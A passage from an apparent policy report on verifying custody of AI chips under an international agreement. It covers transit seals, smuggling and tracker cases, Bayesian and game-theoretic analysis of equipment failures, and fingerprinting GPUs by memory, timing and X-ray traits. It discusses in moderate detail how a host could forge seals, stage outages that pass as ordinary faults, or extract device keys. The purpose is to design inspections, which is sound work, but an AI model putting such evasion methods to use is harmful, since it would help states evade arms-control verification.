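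**Covert access** is harder to detect than an open inspection and may be just as lawful in the country where it happens. In 2014 Glenn Greenwald reported in *The Guardian* on a leaked US National Security Agency document. It described how the agency intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installed surveillance tools and repacked the goods with a factory seal. An intact manufacturer's seal is therefore weak evidence that a government hasn't opened a shipment. The inspectorate's seals need features that even a well-equipped agency can't copy or obtain, such as the random scratches inside a metal cap.

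US authorities have secretly put location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China, according to two people with direct knowledge of the practice cited in *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (Reuters, published in The Citizen, August 2025). People in the supply chain described a 2024 case in which shipments of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. US agents sometimes get a warrant and sometimes only administrative approval, and they may or may not tell the company. Reuters could not establish how often they do this, and Dell said it knew of no such government programme.

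A tracker doesn't change what a chip can do, but anyone who has a server open long enough to hide one may also be able to reach the server's firmware, and the two intrusions look alike to inspectors. Inspectors should search for trackers while packing. If they find none and one turns up in the same crate on arrival, somebody has defeated the seals. If they do find one, they have to decide whether to seal it in, and a host may object that the tracker would reveal the location of its chip store to a foreign government.

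**Substitution** usually needs more preparation than the other three because someone has to have replacements ready. US prosecutors' allegations about Super Micro servers suggest that smugglers will go to that trouble. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, a Bangkok company bought about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers, which then went to China. To fool compliance officers, the conspirators allegedly peeled the stickers off genuine servers with a hair dryer and put them on dummies. A customs officer who compared labels with a packing list would have passed the dummies. The seal on the crated chips is the first defence against such a swap. If it fails, inspectors have to rely on the fingerprints they enrolled before departure.

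### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to avoid transit states. A direct flight between two parties to the agreement involves only their own customs services, which the agreement can bind. Flying costs more than road or sea freight, but the extra cost seems reasonable for a load worth tens of millions of dollars. A plane with a fault may still have to land somewhere else. Connecting flights give much less protection, as the seizures at Kuala Lumpur show.

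If the chips have to cross a third country, the parties can make an agreement with it beforehand. GATT's drafters accepted that neighbouring countries could make transit agreements as long as these didn't harm other members or limit their freedom of transit. Article V also requires a state to treat transit goods from any member at least as well as those from any other country. Faster clearance reserved for chips from the United States and China might therefore draw complaints. It would be easier to defend if it were open to any shipment under an approved type of seal. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by those two countries could attract nearly all other states, so most transit states would be parties. Even then, each country would have to change its customs rules and train officers at border posts.

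Such an agreement could usefully require an inspector to be present whenever officers open a crate. The inspector can watch what they do and fit a new seal at once, so continuity of knowledge is not broken. This would work at a large airport with a few hours' notice, but at a remote border post it could hold up a lorry for a day or more. Officers who suspect a bomb can't wait for an inspector, so the rule needs an exception for immediate danger.

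Photographed re-sealing doesn't depend on an inspector being nearby. The TIR Convention already contains parts of it. Officers must record new seals, and for heavy or bulky goods the office of departure can require photographs with the carnet. A protocol for chips could be short enough to print on the crate:

1. Photograph every face of the crate and both seals, and write down the seal numbers and the time.
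2. Open the crate in view of a camera that shows the officers' hands, and record who is present.
3. Close it with a new seal from a numbered kit that travels with the load.
4. Photograph the new seal, enter its number in the custody record and send a copy to the inspectorate.
5. Put the broken seals in a bag and leave them with the crate for the laboratory.

An intruder couldn't use the kit to hide an opening, because the new seal's number would differ from the one in the record. The protocol's weakness is that the officers provide most of the evidence. If inspectors trust the officers, good footage may preserve every claim about the crate. If they suspect the transit state, the new seal establishes only the time the gap ended, and the crate needs a full check on arrival.

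### Immunity and smuggling

The parties could also try to forbid anyone from opening the shipment, as governments have done for the diplomatic bag. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, nobody may open or detain the packages that carry official papers and articles between a government and its embassies, and transit states must respect this too. Chips for a commercial data centre would not qualify, so the chip agreement would have to create a new status. That status would not bind states outside the agreement, which are the ones most likely to open a crate without notice.

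Immunity from inspection would also protect smugglers. Malaysian officers found the 30 servers because they could check a declaration that turned out to be false. A chip inspectorate needs customs services to keep making such checks, since seals on declared chips provide no evidence about undeclared ones. If a mark on a crate stopped officers from opening it, smugglers would copy the mark, and the alleged sticker swap suggests they would find this easy. Drug and weapons traffickers could use the mark too.

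Supporters of immunity could reply that it could depend on the inspectorate's register instead of a mark. An officer could look up the crate's seal number there and see whether the crate was due at that border that day. The protection would apply only if the entry matched and an inspector had watched the packing, so a load packed by company staff alone would not qualify. Officers could still weigh the crate and scan it from outside.

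A rule in the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations could deal with any remaining suspicion. If officials have serious reason to believe that a consular bag contains something it shouldn't, they can ask a representative of the sending state to open it in front of them. If the sender refuses, the bag goes back where it came from. A similar rule for chips would let a transit state keep a suspicious crate out of its territory without breaking the seal. This would answer most of the smuggling objection, but it would leave little of the immunity, and the result would be close to the rule that officers open a crate only with an inspector present. The inspector rule is probably the better one to negotiate, because customs services would give up much less.

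### One crate out of 40

Suppose 40 crates, each holding 40 H100s, travel to a storage site in another country in two lorries, 20 crates to each. Each lorry has a customs seal on its doors, and each crate has a metal seal and an electronic one. At 14:10 on Tuesday, officers in a transit state that is not party to the agreement open the first lorry and crate 17 without telling the inspectorate. They find servers, as declared. They close the crate with a seal of their own, reseal the lorry and note both new seals on the carnet. The lorries reach the storage site at 10:10 on Wednesday.

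Crate 17 needs a full check. Its electronic seal recorded an opening at 14:10 and no closing, because the officers cut the fibre loop. The monitoring gap is 20 hours, even if the officers spent only half an hour at the crate. The customs seal might shorten the gap, but the inspectors didn't attach that seal and have no photographs of it from Tuesday.

Inspectors can quickly confirm that the 40 chips are present by recounting them. To confirm that they are the same chips and that nobody has altered them, inspectors need the tests described in a later section. They can't confirm that nobody used the chips, but they can calculate the most use that was possible. In 20 hours, 40 H100s could perform about 10^21 operations at the speed assumed earlier, roughly a tenth of the draft's threshold for monitoring training. Anyone using them would also have needed power and cooling on the road.

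The other 19 crates on that lorry have lost only the protection of the door seal. Each still has its own two seals, so inspectors examine the crate walls and fibre loops, read the electronic logs and send the metal caps to the laboratory, as they would after any journey. If everything passes, those crates can stay closed. The 20 crates on the second lorry get the same checks, and the seal on that lorry's doors is also unbroken.

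This works only because every crate has its own seals. If one fibre loop had run through all 20 crates on the first lorry, cutting it to reach crate 17 would have removed the electronic evidence for the other 19 too.

An inspector might suspect that someone opened crate 17 in plain sight to distract from careful tampering with another crate. She would do better to examine the seals on all 39 other crates closely than to open a few at random. If just one of the 39 had been tampered with, opening four would find it only about one time in ten. Opening crates would also destroy good seals and give people another chance to tamper with the servers.

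Suppose one of those sets fails because the laboratory finds that the metal cap from crate 23, on the same lorry, is a forgery. Then somebody had access that the customs record doesn't mention, and was skilled enough to make a false seal. Inspectors would have good reason to open all 20 crates on the first lorry, including the 18 whose seals passed.

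## How can inspectors tell an accident from tampering?

The forged cap on crate 23 leaves little doubt that somebody tampered with the load, but most failures are harder to interpret. Suppose the camera in the store with 25 crates stops sending pictures at 02:10, and by morning the electronic seal on crate 6 has stopped reporting too. A storm or an intruder could have caused both failures. Inspectors may never be certain which it was, but they can estimate the probability of each explanation and decide what else to check.

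### Evidence after a failure

Inspectors can start with the devices' own records. If state-of-health data show a seal's battery weakening for three weeks, the battery probably ran out. An accident is much less likely if the seal's last message records that someone opened its housing. The IAEA protects its camera data with three layers of cryptography, so an intruder would find it hard to forge a last message that looks harmless.

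Inspectors next check power and weather records. The grid operator's log may show that the district lost electricity at 02:09, but inspectors must also determine whether that would have stopped these devices. The IAEA's current cameras can run on batteries for extended periods, so a ten-minute power cut would not explain why one of them stopped.

Inspectors can also compare when the camera and the seal failed. A lightning surge would probably stop both at the same moment. A long blackout would stop the camera days or months before the seal, because the seal's battery lasts longer. An intruder would want the camera to stop a few minutes before he reached the crate.

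Neighbouring sensors can help inspectors narrow down the cause. If the other 24 seals use the same network and kept reporting, a network fault is unlikely to explain why crate 6's seal stopped reporting. That leaves causes close to the crate, such as an intruder, a forklift or a defective seal.

Crate 6 also has a metal seal. If the laboratory finds that the cap is genuine, and the crate walls and wire are sound, probably nobody opened the crate. Inspectors can then keep relying on their earlier findings even if they never learn why the electronic seal failed.

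Access logs are weaker evidence when the host keeps them, because the host can delete entries. Inspectors can still interview anyone who does appear in the logs, such as an electrician who visited at 02:05 without a work order.

Inspectors can also consider the host's conduct, particularly whether it reports the failure promptly and preserves the damaged equipment. After the Karaj incident, inspectors found that a destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing from the remnants, according to Bloomberg's *Nuclear Monitors Say Surveillance Gear Missing in Iran* (2021). Iran had suggested sabotage, but that alone did not explain the missing parts.

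Slow cooperation is poor evidence of guilt because it is common. The IAEA (2020) reported that in 2019 it needed extra effort to get clarification or support from 21 states when resolving questions and anomalies. Three states restricted access to parts of declared facilities. The agency still judged that nothing it found raised a proliferation concern.

### A fault that resembled tampering

In the late 1990s, the IAEA's new digital cameras began to lose their internal settings and put the wrong dates and times on pictures. An intruder who had replaced footage might have left similar traces. The cause was innocent, but *Lessons Learned in Testing of Safeguards Equipment*, by Pepper, Farnitano and colleagues, describes how long it took to find.

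The agency had approved the cameras in July 1998, and they failed periodically over the next year. The designer suspected an oscillator circuit and issued new firmware in December 1999, but cameras with the new firmware failed in the same way between March and June 2000. Investigators tried magnetic pulses and electrical disturbances, but neither reproduced the fault. In August 2000 the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation, reproduced every symptom by bombarding a camera with neutrons. Neutrons can corrupt data in memory chips, and the agency had installed cameras where neutron radiation was high but had never required them to withstand it.

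Field tests had given little warning. They produced one failure in 170 unit-months (a unit-month is one unit running for one month), which investigators attributed to bad grounding. With so little testing, the results are statistically compatible with an average time between failures of anywhere from two and a half years to several centuries.

In a chip store, heat, dust or a poor power supply could cause faults as puzzling as those from a nearby reactor. The inspectorate should measure those conditions before it installs any equipment. It should also keep every failed device until someone has reproduced the fault, because a plausible explanation can be wrong, as the oscillator theory was.

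### How often equipment fails

The IAEA restricts its annual reports on safeguards implementation, but a law blog has published copies of some. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2014* (2015), the agency wrote that its digital surveillance systems, unattended monitors and electronic seals had all exceeded a target of 150 months between failures. It had 785 camera systems in operation at the end of that year. At the target rate, about five of them would have failed each month.

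For 2019 the IAEA instead reported that the same kinds of equipment had exceeded 99 per cent "availability", which it defined as one minus the ratio of failures to uses. Nobody can convert that figure into failures per month without knowing how long a use lasts.

Richter gives three months as an example of how long a device may have to run unattended without failing. A system that fails on average once in 150 months has about a 2 per cent chance of failing in that time, so an inspectorate with 50 such systems should expect about one failure every three months. Individual parts fail more often than this, because the agency reached its target partly by installing spares that take over when a part fails.

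These figures count breakdowns. They leave out metal seals that came back damaged and recordings that were complete but inconclusive, for example because something blocked the view. Public evidence on both is thin. FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017) found that the agency's reports had become less informative about whether inspections met their goals. The agency verified about 23,200 seals in 2014, 25,900 in 2019 and 26,000 in 2023. If one in 1,000 of the 2023 seals had come back with unexplained damage, the agency would have had about 26 such cases that year.

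### From evidence to a probability

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should change a probability. Inspectors multiply their earlier odds of tampering by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under tampering than under an accident. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule.

Before the camera and seal fail, inspectors think there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will tamper with the store that night, or odds of 1 to 99. The chance that both fail on a night without tampering is 0.0005. On a night with tampering it is 0.2, since an intruder might disable both but could also use another method. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.0005 = 400, so after both fail the odds of tampering are 400 to 99, a probability of about 80 per cent.

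Then inspectors learn from an independent record that the power failed that night. During a power cut, the chance that both devices fail by accident is 0.05. The likelihood ratio drops to 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4, so the odds of tampering fall to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4 per cent.

That second result assumes that a power cut is equally likely whether or not anyone is tampering, but a host that controls the local substation can cause one. Suppose the power fails on one ordinary night in 100 but on half the nights when someone tampers. The cut is then 50 times more likely under tampering. This raises the likelihood ratio from 4 to 200 and the probability of tampering to 67 per cent, so the power cut does little to clear the host.

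An independent record proves that the power failed, but not why. Even a real storm may not clear the host, which could have had a team waiting for one. Power cuts are more common on nights of tampering whether the host causes them or waits for them, so inspectors should assess both possibilities in the same way, by asking how hard the cut would have been to arrange or exploit. Anyone in the building can trip a circuit breaker, but blacking out a city is difficult and conspicuous.

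| What inspectors know | Prior probability | Likelihood ratio | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both devices failed | 1% | 400 | 80% |
| Both failed in a power cut that the host could not arrange or exploit | 1% | 4 | 4% |
| The same, but with good batteries in both devices | 1% | 100 | 50% |
| Both failed in a power cut that the host could arrange or exploit | 1% | 200 | 67% |
| Both failed, and inspectors expect one attempt in ten years | 0.03% | 400 | 10% |

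The third row assumes that good batteries reduce the chance of a double accident during a power cut from 0.05 to 0.002. Failure of better equipment is stronger evidence of tampering because that equipment is less likely to fail by accident.

The last row shows how much the result depends on the prior. One per cent for a single night is a very high prior, as it implies three or four attempts a year at one store. If inspectors expected one attempt in ten years, tampering would still be fairly unlikely after the same two failures.

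The accident figure should also allow for a shared cause, such as a power cut, that stops both devices. A device that fails once in 150 months fails on about one night in 4,600, so two such devices failing independently would both fail on the same night about once in 21 million nights. Inspectors who used that figure would suspect tampering whenever a thunderstorm stopped both devices. The example's 0.0005 is much higher because it allows for a shared cause and assumes less robust equipment than the IAEA's. Power cuts on one night in 100, each with a 0.05 chance of stopping both devices, are enough to produce it.

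### Repeated failures

A single equipment failure may mean little, but repeated failures at one store deserve attention. Inspectors can compare the store's failure count with the expected number. Suppose an agreement covers 200 stores with ten monitoring systems each, and each system fails on average once every 150 months. Each store would then average 0.8 failures a year. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance that a store has four or more in a year without tampering is 0.9 per cent.

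Four failures would look damning if inspectors watched only that store. Among 200 honest stores, however, an average of nearly two a year would do as badly, and there is an 84 per cent chance that at least one would in a given year. Double failures, at a probability of 0.0005 a night, would happen about once every five and a half years at a single store but about three times a month across 200. Inspectors who investigated only the strangest events, without accounting for how many nights they had watched, would keep finding what looked like tampering.

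It can guard against this by choosing its test before it looks at the data. When a store exceeds the limit, inspectors can watch it more closely and count only later failures. If an honest store had four failures by bad luck, its chance of having four more the next year is still 0.9 per cent, the same as for any other honest store.

The expected failure rate also has to suit the equipment. In *An Analysis of IAEA Surveillance Camera Reliability*, Hooper and Kerr (1984) concluded that the number of frames a camera took before failing was a more useful measure than how long it ran, so a camera that takes a picture every 30 seconds should not share a benchmark with one that takes one every ten minutes. They also assumed a constant failure rate, which becomes doubtful once equipment starts to wear out.

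Even a real excess of failures at one site doesn't prove that the host caused it. If the IAEA had ranked facilities by camera failures in 2000, those with high neutron radiation might well have topped the list, although their operators had done nothing wrong. Inspectors can narrow down the cause by swapping equipment between sites. Faults that follow a camera to its new storage site come from the camera, but if they continue at the old site with the replacement, inspectors still have to determine whether the building or the people in it caused them.

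### Hiding among ordinary faults

A host that knows some failures are normal can deliberately cause a few more and pass them off as accidents, much as a state can hide a small removal of nuclear material within measurement error. The IAEA calls the nuclear version "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for) and warns that it is hard to detect where measurements are poor.

The equivalent at a chip store is staging an outage that looks like all the others. The table uses the same 200 stores and adds one dishonest host that stages three outages a year on top of its accidental ones.

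| Failures in a year that raise an alarm | False alarms a year among 200 honest stores | Chance of catching the dishonest host within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.5 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 19% |
| 6 | 0.04 | 5% |

No limit in the table keeps both false accusations and missed cheating low. To avoid false accusations, an inspectorate has to wait for five or six failures, and it then misses most of the cheating. It can ease this problem by matching its response to the number of failures. Three failures could trigger an extra inspection, which is a small burden on an honest host, while a formal accusation would require physical evidence such as a forged seal.

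A dishonest host also benefits from unreliable equipment. If dust and poor wiring raised the normal rate from 0.8 failures a year to 3, inspectors would have to raise the alarm limit from 6 failures to 12 to keep the chance of any false alarm among the 200 stores below 5 per cent a year. The host could then stage several outages without standing out, and it could bring this about just by neglecting the equipment, without tampering with a camera. An agreement should therefore set standards for power supply and maintenance and require the host to fix any store with too many failures, whatever caused them.

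Inspection games, a branch of game theory, model the choices of both the inspectors and the host. Suppose inspectors can't open crates and examine every seal after each outage, so they fully investigate a random share. If the host would lose nine times as much by getting caught as it would gain from a successful violation, it no longer gains on average from staging an outage once inspectors investigate 10 per cent of them. If an investigation finds tampering only half the time, they have to investigate 20 per cent. The choice must be random, because a host that knew inspectors ignored outages shorter than an hour would stage one of 50 minutes. The IAEA also uses randomisation in planning its inspections, and in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) it described better randomisation as one of the keys to effective safeguards.

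If inspectors investigate outages for years and find nothing, they will be tempted to save the money, and the host will notice. In the simplest game-theory model, both sides choose at random, and the host cheats just often enough to make investigations worth their cost. If a missed violation is 1,000 times as bad as the cost of an investigation, about one outage in 1,000 will be staged. Harsher penalties don't change that share in this model, because inspectors respond by investigating less, but cheaper investigations do reduce it. The agreement can reduce cheating further by fixing in advance the share of outages to be investigated, slightly above the level at which the host no longer gains from cheating, and by funding those investigations whether or not they find anything.

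The model assumes that the host weighs gains against losses and that the penalty will really follow. A government that expects a decisive advantage from one secret training run may accept a 10 per cent risk of exposure.

### Does the cause matter?

One view is that inspectors lose just as much knowledge whether lightning, an enemy or the host destroyed the camera. This fits the IAEA's reports on the bombed Iranian facilities, which describe continuity of knowledge there as lost even though Iran did not carry out the attacks. If inspectors had kept relying on the old figures because Iran was not to blame, they would have been vouching for material they could no longer account for.

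The opposing view is that the response to a break should depend on its cause. Punishing a host for a break caused by a storm would be unfair and would encourage hosts to hide accidents. It would also give a hostile country a reason to sabotage the cameras, since the host would take the blame.

These views answer different questions. Whether a claim about the chips still holds is a technical question that depends on the surviving evidence, while what the host deserves is a political and legal one. A later section covers what the parties should presume when nobody can establish the cause. In Iran, the IAEA partly separated the two questions. It treated the loss of knowledge as a fact, but it called its continuing lack of access to the enriched uranium a matter of compliance, according to Shafaq News. Iran was not responsible for the bombing, but it could decide whether to let inspectors in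 afterwards.

The cause still matters technically because it determines what else inspectors should check. If lightning destroyed the seal on crate 6, they can check that crate and repair the equipment. If someone defeated the seal, every other seal of the same design is in doubt. The monitoring gap may also have begun much earlier, since an intruder who could falsify one report could have falsified the previous month's too. Inspectors should therefore test a host's explanation even when it seems plausible. The IAEA (2026) sought a visit to confirm Iran's statement that one facility had come under military attack.

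Using Bayes' rule, inspectors can report the likelihood ratio and let each government apply its own prior. With a ratio of 400 in favour of tampering, a government that first put the probability of tampering at 10 per cent would raise it to 98 per cent, while one that started at 0.1 per cent would raise it to 29 per cent. They would still disagree, but they would know that the disagreement came from how much they trusted the host before the incident, not from how they read the camera evidence. The ratio itself can still depend on a contested judgement, such as whether the host could have staged the power cut. Inspectors should state that judgement and give the ratio under each answer.

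Inspectors can check the chips without waiting for governments to agree. Even a 4 per cent chance of tampering justifies opening crate 6 if its metal seal is inconclusive, because a check is a small burden compared with 40 altered or missing chips. An accusation needs much stronger evidence. If inspectors accused a host every time the probability of tampering reached 80 per cent, up to one accusation in five would be false.

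## Can individual chips be recognised again after a break?

When inspectors open crate 6, they find five servers with eight H100s in each, which matches the register. This confirms that 40 H100s are present, but not that they are the same chips as before the break. To confirm that, inspectors need a trait of each chip that they recorded before the break and that nobody could have transferred to another chip.

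### Serial numbers and device keys

A matching serial number is weak evidence that a chip is the original. A printed number identifies only the label, which someone can move to a dummy, as smugglers of Super Micro servers allegedly did. A chip can also report its serial number electronically, but the answer passes through software on the server, and whoever controls that software can make it return any number in the register. Inspectors should still read the numbers, because they identify which record to compare with each chip, and a wrong number reveals a mix-up or a careless swap.

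A cryptographic device key is much harder to fake. As in the location checks described earlier, the chip signs a challenge with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the inspector checks the signature with a matching public key certified by the manufacturer. Each challenge is a new random number, so a recorded answer can't be reused. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, note that Nvidia's version, part of a security feature called confidential computing, also signs measurements of the chip's firmware and configuration. They consider Nvidia's version stronger than their own timing method on hardware that supports it.

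But a key is only data, so anyone who extracts it can copy it. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. Someone with physical access to the chip could read out the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. A host would have to do this chip by chip, which is more plausible for one crate than for 1,000 chips. A government might find it easier to pressure the manufacturer. Chinese inspectors, for example, may not want certificates from an American company to be their only proof of which chips are in an American storage site.

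An intrinsic fingerprint, a measurable physical trait that manufacturing variation leaves in a chip, avoids both problems. There is no stored secret to steal, and the inspectorate can record the fingerprint without relying on the manufacturer's certificates.

### Enrolment before the break

A fingerprint is useful only if inspectors enrolled the chip before the break, as they did with the consignment before sealing the crates. Tee and Happel would enrol chips before the manufacturer sells them, which works for new chips, but inspectors would have to enrol chips already sold when they first find them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose security hardware for AI chips and expect a "census" of the chips already in circulation, based on chip makers' records. The census would be a good time to take fingerprints. If a host had already replaced a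 chip by then, however, inspectors would enrol the replacement, so they should also check serial numbers and device keys.

The inspectorate has to keep the reference data where the host can neither read nor edit them. A host that could edit the data could swap a chip and change its record to match, and one that could read them would know what responses a substitute had to produce. The host also needs protection, because an inspectorate could alter a record and then accuse the host of a swap. To guard against this, the inspectorate could give the host a cryptographic hash of the data on the day of enrolment. This short code reveals nothing useful about the data but no longer matches if anyone changes them.

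The data can also leak during enrolment. Many fingerprint tests are programs that run on the server holding the chip. If that server belongs to the host, its software can record every question and answer. Inspectors would do better to move at least a sample of the chips into their own test server. For the rest, they could start the host's servers from software the inspectors supply, with the network unplugged.

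### Start-up patterns in memory

Processors contain fast memory called SRAM. Each SRAM cell stores a bit in two halves that are meant to be identical but never quite are. When the power comes on, the cell settles at 0 or 1 before any program writes to it. Most cells settle the same way every time, and the overall pattern differs from chip to chip. In a few cells, the halves are so evenly matched that the cell settles at random.

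To read the pattern, inspectors have to switch the chip on from cold and copy the memory before anything clears it. The copying is quick, so restarting the server takes most of the time.

For *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020), researchers tested how well such patterns last by switching 16 Arduino boards (small hobby computers) on and off for two years and taking about 175 million readings. The number of bits that differed from the reference rose by 19.3 per cent, less than earlier tests with artificially fast ageing had suggested. Using only the most stable memory cells greatly reduces the number of changed bits. In *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025), strict selection on a microcontroller left at most one changed bit under every condition tested, including five hours of continuous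 running. However, inspectors who select cells this way need more of them to get the same number of usable bits.

This memory is harder to access on graphics processors (GPUs) such as the H100. *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015) reports extracting enough untouched memory from an Nvidia GTX 295, an old gaming card, but finding none that was usable on a newer GPU. Inspectors therefore can't assume they could read the pattern on an H100. Nvidia could perhaps write firmware that copies the pattern before clearing the memory, but inspectors would then have to trust that firmware.

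### Circuits built to be different

Start-up memory is one kind of physically unclonable function (PUF), a component whose output depends on tiny manufacturing variations. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that even the manufacturer can't predict or control these variations. Designers can also build circuits specifically to measure the variations.

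A ring oscillator is a loop of logic gates whose signal flips back and forth at a speed that depends on small delays in the gates. A ring oscillator PUF compares two loops and records a 1 if the first is faster and a 0 if it isn't. Heat slows both loops, so the comparison cancels much of its effect, but a change in temperature or voltage can still reverse the result when the two loops run at nearly the same speed. An arbiter PUF instead sends two signals along paths that depend on the inspector's input and records which signal arrives first. It accepts a very large number of different inputs.

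*PUFs* (2012), a conference talk, describes an evaluation on 96 purpose-built test chips. Each chip carried 256 arbiter PUFs, 16 ring-oscillator PUFs and 12 memory-based PUFs. These circuits need power and respond almost at once, but they have to be designed into the chip, so inspectors can't add them to existing H100s. They would be more useful as a requirement for future accelerators, where they could share a chip with the security hardware that Aarne and Petrie propose.

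### Timing differences between graphics processors

Timing tests need no special circuit. A GPU contains many small processing units, and manufacturing leaves some slightly faster than others. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that even a web page can measure these differences. The page gave a slow calculation to selected units, timed the result and repeated this with others. The laboratory tests covered 88 computers and phones. Among ten identical computers with Nvidia GTX 1650 gaming cards, the method picked the right one 95.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Among 23 computers with one type of Intel graphics, it was right 63.7 per cent of the time. About two seconds of measurement gave nearly the best accuracy.

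*LockedApart* (Laor and Oren, 2025) replaced the timing with a program that made parts of the GPU compete for a shared lock and recorded the order in which they got it. On six computers with GTX 1650s, this was 16 times as fast as the older method and, in Chrome, 1.5 times as accurate.

Tee and Happel adapted a similar race to the H200, a data-centre accelerator closely related to the H100. The cores compete to increase a shared counter, and the number each core reads shows when its turn came. The inspector chooses a number, called a seed, that determines which threads take part and how long they wait, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. They rented 24 H200s and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. A run took about 2.9 seconds. They used eight runs as the reference and two for checking, and the closest match was the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time.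 When they used the better of two checking runs, it was right every time.

This is the most relevant result for a chip inspectorate, but it doesn't yet justify relying on the method. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the perfect score extends down to 98.5 per cent, which would mean 15 wrong identifications in a store of 1,000. The comparison also involved only 24 chips, all of them enrolled. A substitute from outside the register would also have a closest match in it, so inspectors need to know how close a match must be to rule out a substitute. Readings from different H200s were mostly well separated, but two readings from the same H200 occasionally differed a lot.

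Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, measured how long each core takes to fetch data from a cache that all the cores share. The L40 is a data-centre GPU with 142 active cores. Two L40s had almost the same average delay, about 278 clock cycles, but the delays of individual cores typically differed between the chips by about 12 cycles. Repeated measurements of one core varied by less than a hundredth of a cycle. A classifier told the two chips apart every time.

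Alpay and Başaran acknowledge that two chips can't show how often a pair among thousands would look alike. They suspect that part of the difference between their two comes from which cores the manufacturer disabled, since each L40 uses 142 of the 144 on the silicon. There are 10,296 ways to choose the two disabled cores. If that choice accounted for most of the fingerprint, nearly 50 pairs in a store of 1,000 L40s would share one, even if every choice were equally likely. They also cite earlier measurements in which the average delay on an H100 was about the same for every core, so a fingerprint for H100s would have to use the delays between each core and each part of the cache.

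Other timing tests identify only a chip's model. Alpay and Alpay mapped memory delays on five GPUs, each of a different type. The cores of the H200 split into two groups of 66, those of the newer B200 into two groups of 74, and those of the older V100 didn't split. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses small rounding differences in arithmetic for the same purpose. Such tests would expose a cheap GPU labelled as an H100, but not an H100 swapped for another H100.

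### The effect of switching off

Crated chips travel without power for two days and must be restarted, perhaps in a colder room, before anyone can check them. Laor and colleagues found that restarts can make a timing fingerprint much less reliable. Their classifier had identified a set of older Intel computers with up to 93 per cent accuracy, but when they trained it before a restart and tested it afterwards, accuracy fell to 50.3 per cent. Some computers kept a stable fingerprint, while others had a noticeably different one after each restart.

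The results may be better on data-centre accelerators, where inspectors can run their own program directly instead of through a browser. But the evidence so far comes from chips that stayed on. Alpay and Başaran kept an L40 at full load for an hour and found its delays practically unchanged, and Alpay and Alpay did the same with a gaming card for six hours. Tee and Happel list transport, power cycling and temperature among the conditions they still have to test.

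An inspectorate could find out fairly cheaply whether timing matches survive a journey. It could enrol a few hundred accelerators, pack them in crates, drive them around for two days, restart them in a different building and count how many still match. Until someone has done that, a failed timing match after a journey is weak evidence of substitution.

### Surfaces and X-rays

Inspectors can compare some traits without switching the chip on. The casing around a chip, called the package, has a fine surface texture that they could photograph under fixed lighting. The IAEA uses the random scratches inside its metal seals in the same way. But an accelerator sits under a heat sink. Removing the heat sink requires careful work on every chip, and cleaning off the heat-conducting paste could change the surface.

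Inspectors could also add a random pattern to the hardware. A reflective particle tag is a patch of clear adhesive containing tiny reflective flakes, whose positions nobody can easily reproduce. NTI lists two papers on such tags for arms control and safeguards, from 2009 and 2010. The tag would identify whatever part it was stuck to.

X-rays can show the hundreds or thousands of small solder joints between a chip's package and the circuit board. Each joint can contain gas bubbles of random size and position. Electronics factories already X-ray these joints to look for defects. Inspectors would have to take each board out of its server and put it in an X-ray machine, so the check would take minutes. The manufacturer may also object to detailed images of its product.

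The inspectorate would have to measure its own error rates for both methods on accelerators that had been through normal handling. Even so, these methods are important for identifying chips that no longer work. A dead chip can't respond to a query or run a timing test, so a host could sell a working H100, put a broken one in its place and report a breakdown. The technical body in the draft by Scher and colleagues has to identify a broken chip before it can certify that the chip has been destroyed, so it needs at least one fingerprint that can be read without powering the chip.

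### How close is close enough?

Two readings of the same chip are seldom identical, so inspectors have to decide how much difference to accept. This limit is simplest to calculate for a fingerprint made of bits, such as a start-up pattern.

If a fingerprint has 256 independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, two different chips disagree on 128 bits on average. If inspectors accept any chip that differs from its record by 64 bits or fewer, the chance that a different chip passes is below about 3 × 10^-15. If each bit of the right chip's fingerprint has a 10 per cent chance of changing between readings, that chip differs from its record by about 26 bits on average, and almost never by more than 64.

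Real fingerprints fall short of these assumptions in several ways, some of which matter much more than others. The table keeps the limit of 64 bits and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that a different chip passes | Chance that the right chip fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal case, 10% of bits change | Below 3 × 10^-15 | About 2 × 10^-12 |
| 20% of bits change | Below 3 × 10^-15 | About 1 in 50 |
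| Every bit has a 75% chance of being 1 | About 1 in 70,000 | About 2 × 10^-12 |
| Bits always agree in groups of four | About 1 in 26,000 | About 1 in 7,000 |

**Ageing and temperature** make a genuine chip harder to recognise. An increase like the one on the Arduino boards would raise the 26 changed bits to about 31, which is harmless. A large temperature difference could matter more. If one bit in five changed, about 20 genuine chips in a store of 1,000 would fail. Inspectors could prevent this by accepting up to 80 differing bits. Fewer than 1 in 100,000 genuine chips would then fail, and a different chip would still pass in fewer than 1 in 100 million comparisons. Inspectors have to choose the limit before the break, or the host will accuse them of adjusting it to get the result they wanted.

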